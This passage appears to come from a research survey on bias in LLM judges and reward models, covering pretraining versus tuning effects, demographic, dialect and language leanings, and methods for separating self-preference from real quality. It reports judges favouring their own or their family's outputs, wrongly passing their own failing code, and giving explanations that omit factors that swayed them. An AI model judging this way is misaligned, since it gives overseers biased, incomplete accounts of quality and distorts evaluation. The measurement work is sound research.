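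The gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings stabilized about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from a different collection, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed with more data and closed at roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference. But a reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained at the largest amount of data. In the Skywork run, that gap seemed to widen.

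Two older reward models, one built from Gemma and one from Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developer used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The new training runs were similarly constrained because they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training every weight might close the gap with fewer labels, so 100,000 is a result for this setup and these two values, not a general threshold.

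### From reward models to prompted judges

All of this concerns reward models, and Christian and colleagues did not test prompted judges. But they found the split in the same instruction-tuned weights that a prompted Llama or Gemma judge uses, which is a reason to expect a similar bias.

That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. How likely a model is to answer "Freedom" is different from how it judges someone else's answer. The tests by Li, Fan and colleagues also suggest that a prompted judge uses more than the responses' probabilities. A direct test would ask Llama and Gemma judges to compare two equally good pieces of advice, one stressing independence and the other friendship.

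Real candidates are also much longer than one token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched for high-scoring longer answers and found similar patterns, but for dialect, results from single tokens and longer texts disagree. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In the one-token test, tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in the standard versions. Elle then gave the models reasoning problems in either dialect, each followed by the same correct answer. On average, the models scored the standard version slightly higher for algorithm problems and the AAVE version slightly higher for logic and planning problems.

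On average, the reward models from the research institute AI2 preferred standard English when they were trained from the base Llama model, but AAVE when they were trained from an instruction-tuned Llama. Yet AAVE was harder to predict than standard English for all nine base models that Elle tested, so text that is unfamiliar from pretraining evidently doesn't always get a lower reward.

In these problems the dialect was in the question, so the test provides little evidence about how judges treat candidates written in AAVE. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which reward models reversed their choice between responses when the text was in African American Language, and in some cases this led them to prefer the less helpful or less harmless response. One-word answers are therefore useful for finding where a bias comes from, but they are a poor guide to how much it affects ordinary verdicts.

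### Exchanging the tuning data

Another way to separate pretraining from later tuning is to swap the tuning data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models with published instruction data. In a method they call cross-tuning, they tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. Similar biases in models with the same base would suggest that the biases come from pretraining, while similar biases in models tuned on the same data would suggest that they come from the instruction data.

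The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage of a budget to allocate, both with and without first asking whether the percentage would be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each tuned model had 32 such scores, and the researchers checked which way of grouping the models put those with similar scores together.

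Grouping by base model separated the models better than grouping by instruction data. Its silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and an average of 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same base still varied a great deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining text.

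Pretraining may determine how a model reacts to later tuning, even when the base model shows no bias. Itzhak and colleagues tested OLMo and T5 for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the models' instruction data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. Finding no bias in a base model therefore would not rule out pretraining as the cause of a bias that appears after tuning.

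A study of preference training found a similar pattern in how models balance honesty and kindness. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenes in which, for example, a baker asks an expert how a cake tasted. The scene states how many stars the expert would privately give the cake, and the model chooses the expert's reply from eight phrases such as "not amazing". From many of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

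Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms. The models shifted most in the first quarter of training. As expected, the dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions produced more informative choices, and the one that stresses harmlessness produced kinder ones. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every dataset and algorithm, and further training did not make the two models converge.

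One algorithm was an exception, because under it the balance that models projected between honesty and kindness settled near the same value in all four combinations. The developers had already instruction-tuned both models before the experiment, so some of the lasting difference between the models may come from that tuning.

### Whose judgments a judge matches

People disagree about questions such as how offensive a comment is, and the disagreement partly follows age, race and education. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested which groups' ratings prompted judges match most closely. The judges were 23 open models, including 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. The researchers compared each judge's probabilities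 for the five ratings with the ratings each group of annotators gave. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the judge and the group are entirely at opposite ends of the rating scale.

All the base models and most of the tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black or Asian annotators. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned models. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving 36% of the probability by one point on the scale. Judges also matched college-educated annotators best, but matched men and women about equally well.

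Part of the racial gap comes from the measurement. When only one or two Black annotators have rated a text, their ratings form a jagged distribution that any judge will match poorly. Correcting for the number of annotators shrank the gaps, but the groups stayed in the same order for the tuned models and most of the base models.

So this leaning is already present in base models, and instruction tuning roughly halves it. Tuning changes other leanings in less welcome ways. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most tuned models were closest to the youngest. Telling judges to answer as a member of a particular group brought base models closer to every racial, gender and education group tested. But it moved tuned models further from Black annotators (by 0.033 on average), Asian annotators and women.

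Tuned judges seem to exaggerate demographic differences when asked to answer as a member of a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but asking the judges to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were very close to average, yet asking the judges to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

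Nearly all the models lean toward the same annotators when they get no such instruction, so averaging several judges won't cancel the bias. *Jury Duty* (2026) reports a similar bias toward American ratings in judges that read images.

Information about a candidate's author can also affect judges' verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving the author's age or education changed verdicts, while gender labels had no consistent effect. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned age, so reading them would not have revealed its effect. Biases like these could come from pretraining or from later tuning.

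### English and other languages

Pretraining text contains far more English than most other languages, so judges might inherit a language preference from it. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The prompt told judges to ignore the language. A judge without a language preference should be equally accurate whichever answer is in English, so the researchers measured the difference in accuracy between when the correct answer was in English and when the incorrect one was.

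Most judges favored the English answer when the question was in English. When it was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained specifically as a multilingual judge, almost always favored the language of the question. The bias therefore depends on the question's language and on later training, as well as on how much English was in the model's pretraining data.

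Judges may favor English text because it usually has low perplexity. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language as a variable to the statistical model improved its predictions most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

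The true share could be larger. Zhou, Luo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the answers in each judge's own style before measuring perplexity, which they acknowledge adds noise. Perplexity is also averaged per token, and models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide unfamiliarity. Across 23 languages, the average surprisal per token was nearly the same, while the total surprisal for the same content varied by a factor of 2.6.

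Their main result is that languages with less training data tended to get higher scores, the opposite of a preference for English. They gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same content in professional translation, scoring one response at a time. On a five-point scale, the prompted judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and several Western European languages near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest average. On a set of safety questions, one reward model with a single cutoff for all languages accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

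Unfamiliarity also explains part of this, but in the opposite direction. Languages that were less predictable to the models got higher scores. Within a single language, however, less predictable chat responses tended to get lower scores. Language still mattered after the researchers controlled for predictability. They suggest that judges apply a lower standard in less familiar languages.

That could reconcile the two studies. A judge given an English answer beside a Yoruba one can compare them, but a judge given only one answer has to rely on its expectations for that language. However, the studies used different judges and tasks, and the prompted judges in the second also got their instructions in the language they were scoring. Until someone runs both formats on the same answers, the safest conclusion is that the direction of the bias depends on the format. A leaderboard could favor a generator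 that answers in Hindi if it uses single scores, or one that answers in English if it uses paired comparisons.

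## How can favoritism toward a generator be told from real quality?

The simplest test for favoritism counts how often a judge prefers its own answers, but those answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. By this count, Claude Opus 5 is more biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, compared with 89.5% for Sol.

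Compared with the other judges' rankings, Sol appears to favor its own answers more than Opus does. Opus gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.0, while the other seven judges gave them about 2.0, the best average of any model. Sol gave its own answers about 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7, slightly worse than the middle of the list. Opus therefore ranked its answers about one position higher than the other judges did, and Sol about three. A low win rate can also be misleading, since Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons but still ranked its answers 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did.

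Physicians have not finished rating these answers, so Sol could in principle be right and the other seven judges wrong. Correcting for favoritism requires a standard for what the verdict should have been, and each way of setting that standard requires different assumptions.

### Other models or people as the standard

One option is to compare a judge's verdicts with those of models outside the comparison. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold judgment" of which response in each pair was better. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus their win rate under the gold judgments.

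On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. When Llama judged the same pairs, it chose Qwen's response 50.0% of the time. The difference between the two judges suggests that Qwen slightly overrates its own responses, but compared with Qwen's gold win rate of 54.5%, it underrates them by 2.2 points.

In the researchers' model of the score, $\delta$ is the quality gap between the judge's response and its rival's, $b$ is the judge's extra favor for its own response, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a gap into a probability of winning. The DBG score is the average over all instructions of

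$$\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta).$$

This removes the advantage that a better response would have anyway, but the DBG score still depends on the quality gap $\delta$. If the responses are equally good, a bias of 0.4 raises the win rate from 50% to 60%. If the judge's own response is much better, with $\delta=3$, the same bias raises it only from 95.3% to 96.8%. Two judges with equal biases can therefore get quite different DBG scores if one judge's responses are closer in quality to the responses they are compared with.

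The method also assumes that the gold judges' biases are small or cancel out, which would be false if all three favored the same style. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of responses from Llama-3.1-70B and its much smaller relative Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the larger model's response 63% of the time, and the gold judges chose it 66% of the time. People and the gold judges agreed on 74% of pairs, compared with the 54% expected by chance at those win rates. This reasonably supports the gold judgments when the difference in quality is large, but 100 pairs are too few to confirm a bias of two points.

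Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores as the standard and allowed for judges that use the scale differently from people. In simplified notation, their regression is

$$\text{judge's score}=c_j+\beta_j H+d_j\,[\text{own}]+e_j\,[\text{relative}].$$

$H$ is the average score from three trained human raters. The leniency term $c_j$ raises or lowers all of judge $j$'s scores, and the sensitivity $\beta_j$ is how much they rise when the human score rises by one point. The self-preference $d_j$ is added only to scores for the judge's own outputs, and the family preference $e_j$ only to scores for outputs of other models in its family. With a sensitivity of 0.8, no leniency and a self-preference of 0.25, an output that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

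This approach assumes that people share any other biases the judge has. If the judge likes long answers more than people do and its own answers are short, its length bias can hide its self-preference. Noise in the human scores also means that the regression removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can look like self-preference when the judge is a strong generator.

### Answers with a known solution

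A computer can check answers to mathematics, factual and programming questions, so these tasks offer a firmer standard of quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on these tasks. They used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so that they could tell whether a judge's preference for its own answer was deserved.

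A judge's legitimate self-preference ratio is the percentage of times its own answer was correct when it chose that answer. Its harmful self-preference propensity is based on the pairs in which its own answer was wrong, and is the percentage of those in which it chose that answer anyway. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 96.6% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both can be high because the model was seldom the one with the wrong answer.

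The legitimate ratio is a poor measure of fairness, however. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and always votes for itself, regardless of the other answer. Its legitimate ratio is still 95%. Its harmful propensity is 100%, which exposes the problem, but that figure is based on only five pairs. Tests of strong models therefore need many problems to produce enough errors.

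A known solution shows which answer is correct, but not why the judge chose the wrong one. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at judging other models' solutions to it. It would then often choose a wrong answer, whether the answer was its own or another model's.

### An equally wrong answer from another model

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation directly. They first split a judge's votes for itself into earned and unearned ones. Let $A$ be the proportion of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better than its rival's. Let $E$ be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those pairs, and $U$ the average probability that it does so in the remaining pairs, where its own answer is worse. The judge's total excess of votes for itself is

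$$\text{bias}=AE+(1-A)U-A=(1-A)U-A(1-E).$$

The term $(1-A)U$ is unearned credit for worse answers. The term $A(1-E)$, the credit the judge fails to give its better answers, partly offsets that unearned credit.

A weak model that wins only 10% of its pairs and judges by tossing a coin would have $E$ and $U$ both equal to 0.5, so its bias would be 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. It would appear to favor itself by 40 percentage points even though its choices are random.

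To allow for this, the researchers took the pairs in which the judge's answer was worse and replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival. The question and the rival's answer stayed the same. Write $s_J(y,r)$ for the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $y$ over the rival's answer $r$. With $o_J$ for the judge's own answer and $o_K$ for the substitute from model $K$, the self-preference on one question is

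$$\Delta=s_J(o_J,r)-s_J(o_K,r).$$

The researchers averaged this over questions, and over substitutes where a question had several. These are three of their results, as average probabilities of a vote in percent:

| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
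| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |

The tiny Qwen model behaves much like the imaginary judge that tosses a coin. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave it a DBG score of 41.7 points, one of their largest, but Roytburg and colleagues reused the same responses and found that the model was just as likely to vote for another model's losing response as for its own. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, was much more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, which general confusion cannot explain.

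The paper describes its best-known figures, 89.6% and 51%, inconsistently. According to the introduction, the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and the conclusion puts the remainder at 10.4%. But according to the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant and account for 89.6% of self-preference, which would mean almost the reverse.

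The detailed results, which cover 54 combinations of a judge and a task, support the introduction. Leaving out the four combinations that involve news summaries, the difference is on average 89.6% smaller than the "own worse answer" figure. The difference is still significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations, or 52%, so the abstract's 51% evidently refers to combinations of judge and task, not individual examples.

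The 89.6% is therefore an average of percentage drops in which every combination counts equally. It includes drops of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers the substitute. The drops are measured from a figure that counts every vote for a losing answer as self-preference, including votes that random choice would produce. A large drop from that starting point can still leave a serious bias, as with Llama-3.3-70B, whose figure on factual questions fell by 64% but remained at 23 points.

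How much to trust the differences depends on whether the substitutes are as bad as the judge's own losing outputs. Two outputs can lose to the same rival by different margins. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 was 22.8 points less likely to vote for its own losing summary than for a substitute, but the substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have lost by less.

A judge that wrongly answers 42 to a checkable question may favor any solution that arrives at 42, whoever wrote it. A substitute that arrives at 37 gets no such benefit, so part of the measured self-preference reflects the judge's error about the answer. The researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.5 to −5.4. The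 bias kept the same sign for most judges, but its size depends on how the substitutes are matched.

### Different judges on the same answer

A crossed design keeps the answer the same and changes the judge, so it doesn't need a matching answer. Awuni and colleagues used one with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own outputs, so the study measures preference for the judge's own family.

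A candidate scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0.5 if the winner changed with the order, and 0 if it lost in both. A family's support from a judge is the average of its candidates' scores. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, because the two scores in every pair add up to 1.

Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families 0.460 on average. Some of this 0.160 difference may reflect quality rather than family preference, because the other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 0.544. Qwen's judge scored it only 0.076 higher than they did.

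For Yi, the correction raises the estimated bias instead of lowering it. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other families 0.501, an apparent bias of −0.004. The other judges gave Yi only 0.421, so Yi's judge scored Yi 0.076 higher than they did, the same gap found for Qwen's judge scoring Qwen.

The table shows both calculations for all four families. The row-wise bias compares one judge's scores across families, and the column-wise lift compares one family's scores across judges. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

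| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's average for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Row-wise bias | Column-wise lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The four-part split of the score matrix, $S_{jg}=\mu+a_j+b_g+\gamma_{jg}$, explains the difference. Take family $f$ in a matrix of $n$ families. Along its judge's row, $\mu$ and the judge effect $a_f$ are the same in every cell and cancel when we subtract. The generator effects $b_g$ sum to zero, so the other families' effects average $-b_f/(n-1)$. The same holds for the interactions. The row-wise comparison therefore gives

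$$S_{ff}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{g\ne f}S_{fg}=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff}).$$

The strength of the family, $b_f$, is still in the result. Down the column, every cell contains the same $b_f$, so it cancels, and the judge effect remains instead:

$$S_{ff}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne f}S_{jf}=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(a_f+\gamma_{ff}).$$

In these paired comparisons, every judge gives out the same total number of points, so all the judge effects are zero. With four families, the column-wise lift is then $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$. Qwen's average support from all four judges was 0.563, so its generator effect is 0.063. The row-wise figure overstates Qwen's lift by four thirds of that, or 0.084.

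Across the four families, a standard measure of response strength had a correlation of 0.95 with the row-wise bias and −0.24 with the column-wise lift. Four points are too few to say much about the second correlation, but the first shows how badly response quality can distort the usual row-wise calculation. The average lift was 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), and part of it is associated with how predictable each judge finds the text.

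The judge effect remains when judges give scores instead of choosing winners. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the study by Ansari and colleagues, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This is probably because Terra scores all the models harshly. Rankings remove this problem because every judge assigns the same eight positions.

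The lift from the column-wise calculation can be negative. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison with three judges. The Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

### People as a check on the panel

The column-wise lift compares each judge with the other judges, which have biases too. If the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges favor their own families, they give Qwen lower scores, which raises Qwen's lift. The lift may also reflect real merits in Qwen's responses that the Qwen judge detects and the others miss.

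Awuni and colleagues therefore used human labels as a measure of quality. On 248 pairs where two people had agreed, they estimated how much more a judge supported a candidate when its generator came from the judge's own model family. The estimate was 0.370 on a log-odds scale, or about 45% higher odds. It was 0.382 after they added the human label to the regression. They conclude that controlling for a measure of quality from outside the panel does not weaken the effect.

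This check is weaker than it looks because all four judges scored all 248 pairs, and each pair had the same human label for every judge. The label could therefore hardly explain a difference between judges, and the estimate was bound to stay almost the same. A more informative test would look at which Qwen responses get the extra support from Qwen's judge. If they are mostly responses that people also prefer, Qwen's judge may be the better judge of them. If they are responses that people consider worse, the extra support is favoritism.

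### What averaging over both orders discards

Candidate order affected these judges more than family did. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma's judge, 53.4% for Yi's, 47.3% for Llama's and 42.1% for Qwen's.

Ordinary inconsistency cannot produce the highest of these figures. Suppose a judge picks its preferred response in each pair with probability $p$, independently each time. The winner changes if the judge picks that response only once, which has probability $2p(1-p)$ and is never more than 50%. Suppose instead that the judge ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability $q$. The winner changes if the judge picks the same position in both orders, which has probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. With $q = 0.88$, this is about 79%, the rate for Gemma's judge.

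When a judge's choice flips with the order of the candidates, averaging over both orders gives each candidate 0.5. This keeps position bias from favoring either family, but it also erases any real family preference in those pairs. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with a consistent winner, the average lift rose from 0.067 to 0.211. They rightly do not treat 0.211 as a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group in which Qwen's judge has much more weight than Gemma's.

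Averaging can also create a lift without favoritism. A judge that followed position in every pair would give every family exactly 0.5. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so such a judge from the Yi family would show a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the Yi judge's actual lift. The Yi judge may well favor its own family, but its lift alone is not enough to establish that. Following position could likewise account for 0.041 of Gemma's 0.084 lift. For Qwen and Llama, which got more than 0.5 from the other judges, following position would reduce the lift, so their results are stronger evidence of family preference.

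The same thing can happen with scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeat the task 30 times. All ten then scored every selection on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made it. Because the models wrote no text, a judge could not favor its own writing style. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's selections, the researchers estimated that judges scored their own selections 0.181 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

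Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two adjacent values. Neither clearly favored its own selections. Maverick's scores averaged 5.51 for its own and 5.47 for the others, while Mistral's averaged 5.94 and 6.02. But a judge that gives nearly everything the same high score will seem to favor its own work if the other judges score that work below average. Without these two judges, the estimated self-preference fell to 0.003.

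The adjustments for leniency and quality could not prevent this, because they treat every judge as equally sensitive to quality. A sensitivity term like the one Spiliopoulou and colleagues use would allow judges to differ. Chae and colleagues instead kept all ten judges and let the size of self-preference vary by judge, and again found no significant self-preference overall.

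## Do text judges favor their own model and its relatives?

Many text judges favor their own model's outputs, but some favor other models' outputs, and the same judge can do either depending on the task. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges favored their own answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on general instructions. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference.

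The figure of 1.22 positions slightly overstates how far a judge promotes its own answer, because moving one answer up a ranking moves others down. If each of eight judges moves its own answer up by $d$ positions, the other seven answers fall by an average of $d/7$. The study compares a judge that promotes an answer with seven that demote it, so it measures $d+d/7$. A measurement of 1.22 corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.07.

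The judges in the medical study still favored their own answers when they ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, without a scoring rubric. They were not told which model wrote each answer, and adding labels that named the model reduced the preference by 0.094 positions. The preference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the judges ranked simulated consultations in which each model questioned and advised a patient played by Mistral Small. Showing the judges two turns of the consultation or all eight made no clear difference.

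### Answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality by matching answers. Their 20 models answered 100 instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. Its self-preference score is

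$$\beta=\rho-\rho_{\text{null}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. For the baseline $\rho_{\text{null}}$, the researchers took equal answers from two other models, designated one of them, and counted how often the judge picked that one in both orders.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest $\beta$, at 0.307. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

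Weak judging does not explain why some judges favor themselves and others disfavor themselves. The researchers gave each judge 100 easy pairs, in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Seven judges chose the better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the remaining 13, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavored themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. LongCat and Claude chose the better answer at similar rates, 87% and 84%.

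A judge's general tastes are a more likely explanation. Subtracting the baseline as Yang and colleagues define it cannot remove these tastes, although they argue that it does. The baseline counts each outside pair twice, with each answer as the designated one once, so a taste for one kind of answer cancels out within the baseline. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer has a baseline of 50%. If its own answers are longer than their rivals in 80% of pairs, $\beta$ is 0.30, and if they are longer in only 20%, $\beta$ is −0.30, even though the judge ignores authorship in both cases. A negative score may therefore mean only that a model writes in a way it doesn't reward as a judge.

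Matching answers by quality is also imprecise. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. That is a decent result because the researchers deliberately chose close cases, but in some "equal" pairs, one answer is evidently better.

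### Answers a computer can check

On tasks with a known solution, much of the judges' preference for their own answers is justified because those answers are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that solved more problems voted for their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks), but they also judged more accurately (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). When exactly one answer was right, the two strongest judges' votes for their own answers were correct 81% to 89% of the time on factual questions and code, and even more often in mathematics.

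The exceptions occur when the judge's own answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer in 55% of all mathematics comparisons, but in 86% of those where its answer was wrong and the other was right. On factual questions the figures were 52% and 73%. Some of this reflects the general difficulty of hard problems, since much of the apparent favoritism disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues substituted another model's losing answer for the judge's own.

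Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges read one output at a time and give a yes-or-no verdict on whether it met a specific criterion, a format that might seem to leave less room for favoritism. For each generator, they calculated how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that the generator's outputs had failed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

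In one test, 12 models wrote programs for 177 problems and judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
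| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is very high, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. As a generator it failed only 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed itself on 128 of them, which would raise its pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is modest, but the tests on which it wrongly passed itself would raise its pass rate by almost 29 points. It was nearly as lenient with other models.

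Part of GPT-5's ratio could arise because its mistakes are hard to spot, since a strong programmer's errors tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude's (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 12.80). For gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, the ratio varied widely with difficulty but did not rise or fall steadily. It was 1.13 for programs that the 12 judges assessed correctly 50% to 60% of the time, and 8.36 for a smaller, harder group that they assessed correctly 40% to 50% of the time.

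However, programs with the same test results can still have different bugs. GPT-5 would probably have fixed any bug it noticed in its own program, so the remaining bugs are ones it tends to miss. Claude's program may still contain bugs that GPT-5 would notice. The extra credit GPT-5 gives its own program is still undeserved, but it may come from missing the same bugs again rather than from favoring its own style.

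Self-preference was much weaker with simpler criteria. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3-235B (1.30) were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it was based on only seven wrong passes.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether models resist corrections to their own work. They collected 85 drafts that broke a rule and, for each, one small edit that the official checker confirmed as a fix. After writing a draft, the model decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither model was told that the edit had passed the checker.

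Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is in the opposite direction from self-preference. But the comparison models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they saw, while the four authoring models' rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%. The negative gap therefore mostly reflects strict comparison models. Guey and Bougault conclude that they cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

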